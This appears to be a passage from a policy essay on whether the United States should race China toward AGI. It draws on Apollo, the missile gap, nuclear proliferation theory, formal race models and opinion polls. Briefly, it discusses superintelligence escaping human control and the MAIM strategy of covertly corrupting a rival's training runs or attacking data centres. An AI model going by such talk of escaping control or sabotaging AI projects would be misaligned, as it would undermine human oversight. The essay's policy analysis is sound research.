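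NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes a November 1962 meeting at which Kennedy, NASA's administrator James Webb and other officials discussed whether to spend another $400 million to reach the Moon sooner. Webb wanted a broad programme that would make the United States preeminent in space, and said landing on the Moon was one of its top priorities. According to a summary in SpaceNews, Kennedy wanted it to be *the* top priority, both for NASA and for the whole government. He said the Soviet Union had "made this a test of the system", and that otherwise the country shouldn't be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space".

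The aim of beating the Soviets passes two of the tests for a dominant motive. When it conflicted with general space science, Kennedy put it first, and he said that he wouldn't have paid for the programme without it. But he wanted to win for the prestige. A Moon landing would give the United States no power over the Soviet Union, and its value lay in billions of people seeing who had done it. This is why Apollo could be so public, with televised launches and a date announced in advance. A government that expected AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have much less reason to make its programme public.

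Even so, there were limits to what Kennedy would do to win. Apollo already had a DX rating, the priority for supplies that the congressional commission wants for AI. The question in November was whether to go further and make it a crash programme. Webb and his two deputies strongly opposed this, according to notes published with *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*. Webb feared that rushing would starve supporting projects, such as the robotic craft that would show whether the Moon's surface could bear a landing. Kennedy did not ask Congress for the extra money a crash programme would need. It probably wouldn't have helped, because the lunar module, in which the astronauts would land, took longest, and its designers had technical problems that money couldn't solve.

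The deadline affected how NASA worked more than the Soviets did. In 1963 a new manager, George Mueller, found that the first landing might slip to 1971. NASA responded by testing all the parts of a rocket together in one flight and cutting the number of unpiloted Saturn V flights from six to two. The risky approach worked, but a fire during a launch pad test in January 1967 killed three astronauts and set the schedule back by more than a year.

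At the time of the November meeting there was no solid evidence that the Soviets had a programme to land on the Moon, and they had not yet committed to one. Without a visible opponent, Apollo became harder to defend. Conservatives called for more attention to military uses of space, and many scientists and liberals also objected to the priority Apollo received. The Space Review quotes Kennedy asking Vice President Lyndon Johnson how much of the peaceful programme could be militarily useful and whether he had "any other thoughts" on how to justify it. In a recording released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy told Webb in September 1963 that without a military use the programme would "look like a stunt". So a motive can also weaken while a programme is under way, leaving its leaders to look for a new justification.

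Two days after that conversation, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. He had first suggested this to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal. Kennedy may have wanted to save money or win a propaganda point, but the early date suggests that he had some real interest in cooperating. Khrushchev showed little enthusiasm on either occasion. Congress didn't like the idea either, and in December 1963 it barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. The proposal died soon after Kennedy's assassination.

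Apollo's decline is what one would expect of a programme built to beat a rival. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, before the first landing, and the government cancelled the last three planned missions after the race was won. The Manhattan Project continued after its first rival was defeated because the bomb could be aimed at a new one, whereas a Moon landing had few other uses.

### The missile gap

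When both programmes began, they had a rival that was trying to do something similar. In the late 1950s, by contrast, the United States raced against a Soviet missile force that barely existed. The Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and it launched the satellite Sputnik a few weeks later. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets might be developing the missile on a "crash" basis. The CIA (1975) dates the start of the "missile gap" controversy to this judgment.

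The table compares their forecasts with what they believed after receiving better information. The earlier figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the later ones from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reproduces the secret estimate of September 1961.

| Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
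|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest numbers both times. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, also gained from it. But the CIA had no missile programme to promote, and its forecast for 1961 was still at least six times too high. Soviet boasting was partly to blame. The September estimate noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image" of great missile strength, while the Soviets had decided to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model.

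The analysts were right about the threat from shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within reach of Western Europe. It was a dangerous rival, but it was putting its effort into these missiles rather than longer-range ones. Something similar may be true of China in AI.

After learning that the missile gap it had feared in 1960 didn't exist, the United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles over the next few years. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviets were rapidly building missiles of their own, and the mistaken belief in a gap had helped to produce an arms race. Satellite photographs did much to expose the mistake, but they would reveal much less about a rival's AI.

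### Three explanations for building the bomb

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), offers three explanations that help to sort these motives. The most familiar is security. A state builds the bomb because a rival has it or may soon get it, which in turn frightens other states into building their own. The second is domestic politics. Scientists who want interesting work and funding, military officers who want weapons, and politicians who want votes form a coalition and exaggerate the foreign threat. Weapons programmes are then, in Sagan's phrase, "solutions looking for a problem". The third is norms, or shared ideas of how a state should behave. Some leaders want the bomb because it seems to be what a modern state or great power should have, just as a small, poor country wants a national airline.

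Sagan warns that the security explanation is easy to overrate. Leaders have an interest in saying they acted for the nation's safety, and scholars who know that a country built a bomb can usually find a threat that "must" have caused it. South Africa's president said his country had built its weapons against Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in October 1975. But research had begun in 1971, and the prime minister had approved a small number of explosive devices in 1974. The first device was too big to fit on an aircraft, which suggests that the air force had not been consulted. South African scientists said the original purpose was to make explosives for mining.

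The security explanation also fits India badly. China tested a bomb in 1964, but India waited ten years to test its own device, and the defence minister learned of the decision only about ten days before the explosion. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was very unpopular at the time, and her support rose by a third in the following month. France made its first decisions to develop a bomb before the 1956 Suez crisis, which people often cite as the cause, and President Charles de Gaulle cared more about whether France would still count as a great power. Norms can also discourage states from having nuclear weapons. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 of them in 1991 and gave them up by 1996, partly because by then keeping them would have associated it with states like North Korea.

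All three of Sagan's explanations are useful for the American cases, although he developed them for nuclear weapons and Apollo was not a weapon. Security explains why the Manhattan Project began, and the laboratories, budgets and careers that grew up around it help explain why it continued. Apollo was mostly about standing, since Kennedy wanted to show the world that a democracy could outdo a communist state. The missile gap began with a real fear, which the Air Force and the Democrats then used to their advantage.

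A later comparison of several countries, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that Sagan's alternatives cannot replace the security explanation, because security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. This argument is persuasive for the Manhattan Project. The government spent the $2 billion that Congressman Engel complained about only because Roosevelt's advisers had feared Germany. The argument is less persuasive for India, where the people responsible for security were hardly consulted.

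Sagan's work suggests looking at who attended an AGI project's decisive meetings and when the work began. Speeches about China would be poor evidence of the motive if economic officials designed the project and generals heard about it later, but much better evidence if the money followed a specific intelligence report about a Chinese breakthrough.

### Agreements between rivals in 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements in the summer of 1963, while they were still competing in missiles and space. One, reached in June, set up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The hotline is the obvious precedent for the AI incident channel that American and Chinese officials discussed in 2026. Rivals can easily agree on a hotline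 because neither has to trust the other or give up a weapon.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from those tests was turning up in children's milk, and public alarm put pressure on governments to stop them. The two superpowers could also detect most of each other's tests in these environments from a distance. The treaty still allowed underground tests, because they were harder to tell apart from earthquakes and the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States carried out more tests after signing the treaty than before.

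The treaty therefore made the arms race cleaner but did little to slow it. It still shows that leaders trying to beat a rival may accept limits if they can check compliance and don't have to give up much. Some rules on AI, such as a ban on letting it launch nuclear weapons, might not require giving up much. Checking compliance is more difficult, because training a dangerous model produces no fallout for a rival to detect.

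### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both programmes had goals that everyone could recognise, a nuclear explosion and an astronaut on the Moon. Governments may argue for years about whether a system counts as AGI, which would make it hard to know when a race was over and give them a reason to continue it. The scientists at Los Alamos could also use known physics to work out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable equations for whether people could control a superintelligence, so a similar check would probably take much longer and leave more room for doubt.

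The most important difference is that private companies already lead in AI. In 1942 no company was trying to build an atomic bomb, and one that succeeded would have had only one lawful customer. The government chose the goal, hired the contractors and paid for everything, so it could have stopped the work. An AGI project would begin with companies that already have the goal, the researchers, most of the chips and many paying customers. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion is roughly $35 billion in today's money. Four American technology companies planned to spend more than fifteen times that amount in 2026 alone.

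If China fell far behind and the US government lost interest, its project might end, but the companies would probably keep trying to build AGI because they expect to make money from it. The companies' existence also gives officials reasons nobody had in 1942 to start a project, such as wanting to control the companies or share in their profits.

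## What models and strategic arguments say about racing and safety

AI developers who stopped for a safety check, like the Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, might have to give up much of their lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how careful developers would be if a rival could overtake them during such a check.

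### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. A team with a capability of 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5, so it would lose to a team with a capability of 1 that takes none. The probability that the winning team's AI works as intended equals the team's safety level, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

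A team gets 1 point for building AI safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds it safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*) points, where *s* is the leader's safety. To win instead, it must make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions, which means setting its safety slightly below *s* − *D*. It can then expect roughly *s* − *D* points. This is better for the laggard than letting the leader win if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore has to keep its safety at or below *D*/*e* to stay in front.

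For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety can't exceed 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4. If enmity is 0.2, it can take every precaution and still win. The teams' skill is the same in all three cases, but they mind losing less as enmity falls. The numbers are only illustrative, but the formula comes from Armstrong and colleagues.

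The model gives all teams the same enmity, but only the laggard's affects how much risk the leader takes. The leader takes those risks because the laggard would rather gamble than lose. So if the United States is ahead, the safety of its project depends partly on how much Chinese leaders fear an American victory. A president who promised permanent superiority over China would increase that fear and make it harder for American developers to be careful.

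### The number of teams and what they know

A team's own enmity matters more when nobody knows who is ahead. Cutting safety slightly makes a team slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it dislikes losing. But it also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer for a team with many rivals, so it cuts safety further.

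The percentages in the table are the chances that a race ends in disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
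| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in all of these cases except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These results give some support for merging American AI companies into one national project, because that would reduce the number of teams. But a merger that made the race more hostile could undo most of the benefit. When every team's capability is known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45 percent chance of disaster, and two teams with an enmity of 1 still have a 42 percent chance.

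More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Teams without this knowledge are reluctant to cut corners on safety because they can't tell whether it would help them, whereas teams that discover they are nearly equal know that it would. This counts against rivals being open about their AI, but later work suggests that openness is harmful only in some races.

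### Luck and laggards

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In a race that isn't decisive, a country gains little by giving up safety, because its rival might get lucky anyway, so both sides are careful. Risk usually rises as the race becomes more decisive. Officials who think a few months' lead will decide the race therefore have a reason to cut corners on safety, even if they fear their rival no more than before. The paper warns that unfounded hype could have this effect, and gives the excitement about language models in 2023 as an example. That excitement looks better founded now than it did then.

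Luck also changes the result about openness. If a country can see that it is far behind and that cutting corners probably won't help, it may stop competing. In one of the paper's examples, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a 0.2 lead in final score gives a country at least a 77 percent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile gap, which might not have led to a hurried American build-up if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed Americans that they had a close rival and made them speed up. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model very well, partly because an oversized arsenal is a different danger from a weapon that its makers don't understand.

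In an extension of the model, a democracy becomes less careful when it races against an autocracy that is more willing to risk a disaster. In another extension, the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. This seems closer to AI, where the company in second place also trains powerful models. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less careful. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in any version of the model.

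A bigger lead, however, doesn't always make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that choose between using a new technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, waits unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader is willing to risk using the technology early, and the danger to both countries falls if it catches up. This complicates the case for export controls, which might make the race safer if they left China far behind but more dangerous if they kept it frightened and slightly behind.

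Stafford and colleagues also find that when competitors aren't yet using the riskiest technologies, better safety technology can lead them to take new risks that partly or wholly cancel the safety gain. For example, if researchers invent a more reliable way to monitor AI agents, a government that had kept its most powerful model away from military networks might decide to connect it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, so their decisions didn't depend only on their own appetite for risk. The players had far less at stake than a government would, and no advisers or voters to answer to, so the experiment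 is better evidence about whether falling behind encourages unsafe choices than about how presidents would behave.

Enmity is an assumption in all these models, so they show how a strong wish to beat China would affect safety, but not whether anyone in Washington has that wish. Armstrong's model and its extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues also take each team's capability as given, so they can't be used to judge whether a country should hurry to gain a larger lead.

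### The best case for racing

The formula *D*/*e* gives a reason to want that larger lead, because a leader who is ahead by at least *e* can take every precaution and still win. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about a healthy lead. Rendall and colleagues report that he wanted the United States to put extra work into alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) during an intelligence explosion, and to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

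A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up its own work. Export controls take the first approach, and they don't require American developers to skip safety tests. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument could therefore support both strict controls and careful development at home, although Stafford and colleagues' result suggests that such a policy might be risky if it only partly succeeds.

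Supporters of racing also fear that a careless rival would win if the United States held back. In Armstrong's model, a team with no competitors takes every precaution, so an American withdrawal would make China more careful. But this holds only if Chinese leaders understand the danger and care about it as much as Americans do. If they don't, American restraint might leave a dangerous technology to people less able to handle it.

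Some of the best support for this worry comes from opponents of racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build a superintelligence that either escapes human control or gives China a decisive military advantage. American leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk to human survival to avoid the 20 percent risk of holding back.

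The answer depends on the assumptions. If Chinese dominance were half as bad as extinction, and China could be sure of controlling its system, racing and holding back would be equally bad. If an agreement or better intelligence reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, the United States should hold back. But the example shows that a government could race knowing that it might destroy humanity, and without wanting to dominate anyone.

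Another argument for racing is that it would help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons offered for this. Researchers may learn little about controlling very powerful systems by studying weaker ones, and advanced AI could do some of the research itself. Slowing AI would then slow safety research too, and would delay new medicines and other benefits AGI might provide.

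The traditional military argument is that superior power keeps the peace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* traces this argument to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski but rejects it as a reason to skip safety measures. Organski argued that the stronger side doesn't have to fight to get what it wants, and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. This is most convincing once one side is clearly ahead. It applies less well to the period before that, when the weaker side can see it is running out of time.

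### The danger of war

Katzke and Futerman's argument centres on that period. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every rival, and that governments know this. If the United States were about to build a superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear deterrent, they argue, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small.

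Better security would not solve this problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by hurrying. If it can't, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not do so. Chinese leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race them. The United States might hide its project, but the electricity, chips and researchers it needed would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it still expected to win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have Aschenbrenner's healthy lead.

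Rendall and colleagues consider war one of three main dangers of a race, along with losing to the rival and losing control of AI. But they are less sure that anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless work in data centres. They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change a government's mind. A race could also raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

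These doubts weaken the trap but don't remove it. A government needs much less confidence in superintelligence to spend $100 billion on it than to bomb a nuclear-armed country, so there may be many years in which leaders believe in it enough to race but not enough to fight. Those years would end if one side got close to superintelligence, so a race would be most dangerous just when the leader had the most to gain from slowing down.

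### Whether a lead would buy safety

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance should worry more than other people about losing control of it, though they take no position on how likely that is. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere before anyone gained a decisive advantage. Dominance therefore probably requires a sudden leap, which would leave researchers little time to adapt control methods that worked on weaker systems.

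A lead in AI only improves safety if the country that holds it is willing to give up some of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Other administrations might care more, but the people most likely to start a crash programme to beat China would probably also find it hardest to let China catch up while they checked that their systems were safe.

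Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and finding a problem is of little use to a developer who can't stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each model before a more capable one replaces it. AI researchers might make up for some of the lost time, but in a race their employers would want them to work on the next model instead.

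Good technical research wouldn't remove every danger. It can't produce an agreement that stops the loser of the race from starting a war, decide who may give orders to an obedient AGI, or make legislatures and courts move as fast as the laboratories. Katzke and Futerman especially worry that whoever controlled an American superintelligence could use it against other Americans as well as against China. Harris and Harris argued in the Gladstone blueprint that an American project could at least have checks and balances. That would be difficult if the government ran the project quickly and in secret, though a slower project run by a company would also need oversight.

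It is also unclear how large a lead a country would need to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest it might need to be many generations ahead rather than one. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but have no chance against one at level 29. Leads of that size may be hard to keep, because rivals can distil a model or steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 out of 5, where level 5 means a company can keep out the best-resourced government hackers.

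Winning by a few months might bring neither dominance nor much time for safety, which weakens the case for racing. Losing by a few months also might not be a disaster, which should lower enmity. Fears of a narrow Chinese victory and hopes for a long safety pause are therefore hard to justify together. Holding both requires believing that an intelligence explosion would be fast enough to turn months into a decisive gap, and that people could slow it down once it had started.

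### Whether each side should race if the other doesn't

Much of the argument depends on how a country ranks four outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign numbers to the views of people who support racing, then adjust those numbers to reflect their own objections to these views. Katzke and Futerman use a separate set of numbers. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| What your country does | Supporters of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's adjusted view | Katzke and Futerman |
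|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does the rival | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Races, and so does the rival | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supporters' column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman's column is what they call a trust dilemma, in which a country should race if its rival does but hold back if it trusts the rival to hold back too. With their numbers, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

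Even in the adjusted column, a country does at least as well by racing as by restraint, whatever its rival does. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, but racing is still better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint therefore also depends on one country's choice affecting the other's. If the United States starts racing, China may follow, which would lower the US payoff from 3 to 1. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they don't think any country is certain to.

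Probably the most important disagreement about racing is whether Chinese leaders have already decided to race. The case against racing is strong if they are still undecided, as the evidence on their plans mostly suggests, and much weaker if they have decided. An American official who believes that China is secretly racing will fill in the table differently from one who doesn't, even if both care equally about safety.

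Trust is easier when each side can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, and that such a project would be separate from the wider economy. Neither claim fits the present industry very well, since companies train their most powerful models to sell them. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run, so counting chips may not work indefinitely as a check.

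Rival countries can share safety technology without much trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for controlling AI. A president could share these methods and still try to win the race, although the methods might tempt both countries to use more dangerous systems.

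Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a larger bargain, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it. It would be hard to strike now, since Washington restricts chip sales partly to keep American technology out of China.

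### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang propose that a government that fears Chinese superintelligence could threaten to wreck China's project, and accept that China will make the same threat, instead of building its own. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. American leaders make a similar choice in Katzke and Futerman's example.

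Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a country that sees a rival approaching superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If every major power expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence, and the threats might never have to be carried out.

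Deterrence of this kind could buy time for safety research, and for diplomacy if the threats didn't undermine it. It would also suit a government that cared more about not losing to China than about winning. But it relies on each side knowing what the other is doing. A country knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons, but it would have to judge whether a particular AI model in a particular building was about to become dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a government that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there.

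Cyberattacks might not be powerful enough to deter a country either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries with strong cyber forces have seldom done severe, targeted damage in wartime, and that AI could help defenders find and fix their weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat would be to bomb a nuclear power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics they cite, argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Threats of sabotage also can't stop algorithms and chips from steadily improving, which would eventually let a country build AGI without a huge data centre, so deterrence would probably be temporary.

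Barnett and Scher also argue that mutual sabotage would require AI projects to have enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments couldn't watch and disrupt them. They rate the danger of war as equally high under mutual sabotage and an American national project, but think the danger of losing control of AI would be lower under sabotage because development would be slower. These ratings are their own judgments, and they prefer an international halt to both strategies.

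The Gladstone blueprint's plan to delay China while securing American laboratories would make such a balance very hard to keep. If the plan worked, China would be vulnerable to sabotage and the United States would not. An American government that wanted to win might find that attractive, but Chinese leaders would have little except military force to stop the American project, and they would have a reason to use it early.

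## Surveys, survey experiments and simulated crises

Models of an AI race rely on assumptions about how much each side minds losing. Surveys can measure this among ordinary Americans, and simulated crises give some idea of how people who advise governments would react to a rival close to AGI. Voters would not decide whether to start a national AGI project, and pollsters have mostly asked about leading in AI in general. The survey results are therefore better evidence of which justifications the public would accept than of what would motivate a president.

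### Why Americans want to lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) is one of the few studies of whether Americans want to lead in AI because of China or because of the technology. In the spring of 2025, 2,000 adults rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, with 10 meaning critical to the national interest. They also rated how concerned they would be if China became the leader. The answers were nearly identical, with 37 percent choosing 10 for importance, 38 percent choosing 10 for concern, and 72 percent choosing at least 6 on each question.

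To separate the two motives, RAND compared respondents by how familiar they said they were with applications such as ChatGPT. Those who reported more familiarity gave American leadership a higher rating, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many people want America to lead so that it can seize the technology's opportunities, while worry about China comes from broader views of that country.

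The inference is plausible but weak, because it does not rest on anyone's stated reasons. People who know AI well may work in industries that would profit from American leadership. Or they may think AI matters more in general, and so consider leading in it more important for military purposes too. RAND also did not adjust for political party, which makes a large difference in later data.

Those data come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all. Support looks weaker than in RAND's result, but the scales are too different for a fair comparison. Republicans were much keener to lead than Democrats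 (54 percent against 34), and people over 64 were more than twice as keen as those under 30. Older people may be remembering the Cold War, or they may see AI differently.

Pew also asked which country was ahead. Only 12 percent said the United States, although most experts put American models some months in front, while 36 percent said China and 33 percent weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 percent against 30), and women more likely than men (41 against 31), yet Democrats and women attached less importance to American leadership. One might expect the opposite if fear of China were the main reason for wanting to lead. This doesn't rule out fear of China as a motive, since a person may believe that America is ahead and badly want it to stay there. Comparing large groups can also hide a connection, within each group, between thinking China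 is ahead and caring about American leadership.

Many Americans worry about foreign rivals. In 2025, 87 percent thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15 percent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. A president who cited China to justify a national project could therefore expect many voters to listen.

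### Leading or safety rules

If beating China were the public's dominant motive, people would choose it over safety when the two conflicted. Gallup put a version of this choice to Americans in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes polls by Change Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, commissioned a poll that TIME covered in 2024 and reported later findings in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026).

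| Poll | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or going as fast as possible to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans for the careful approach |
| The same poll | Using America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, or outpacing China to gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% for stopping everyone |
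| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, or developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules that might hand the lead to China, or looser ones | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Keeping powerful AI from adversaries, or faster innovation | Two-thirds to 21% for keeping it from adversaries |

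The largest majority came from a question that made the drawbacks of caution seem small. Gallup asked about keeping rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", but did not mention that China might overtake America as a result. It also combined AI safety with data security, which hardly anyone opposes, and did not specify the rules. Still, 79 percent of the same respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most people who wanted the rules also wanted America to lead. The result is more credible because the sponsor had no obvious interest in it.

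The AI Policy Institute's 2024 questions are harder to interpret because their cautious options also promised to protect America from its enemies. Someone who worried only about China could have chosen the careful approach to stop Chinese agents from getting dangerous tools. Even the option of stopping every country from building powerful AI would deny it to China. Half of the 1,040 respondents chose that option, in what was nearly a question about the purpose of a national AGI project. But the institute described the option as enforcing safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements", which sounds much milder than stopping every country.

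In the institute's 2026 poll of 1,023 likely voters, the threat from adversaries was the reason for restrictions. 64 percent wanted to keep powerful AI away from adversaries and restrict sales of advanced chips when national security required it, while 25 percent would maximise exports. So mentioning a foreign threat doesn't always turn people against rules. Rules look like an obstacle if the danger is that China will invent something first, but they look like protection if it is that China will steal or buy it.

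Change Research's April 2026 poll offers the fairest test because its question mentioned the risk of losing the lead to China. Most of the 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter rules, and more Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, a majority backed slowing Chinese AI, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

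Those voters may have doubted that America would lose its lead, though, since the question said only that it might. Many also expected little benefit from AI, which would make slower progress easier to accept. In a February 2026 poll of 1,741 voters, 70 percent thought AI would change their lives within five years, and of those, 43 percent expected a change for the worse and 25 percent for the better.

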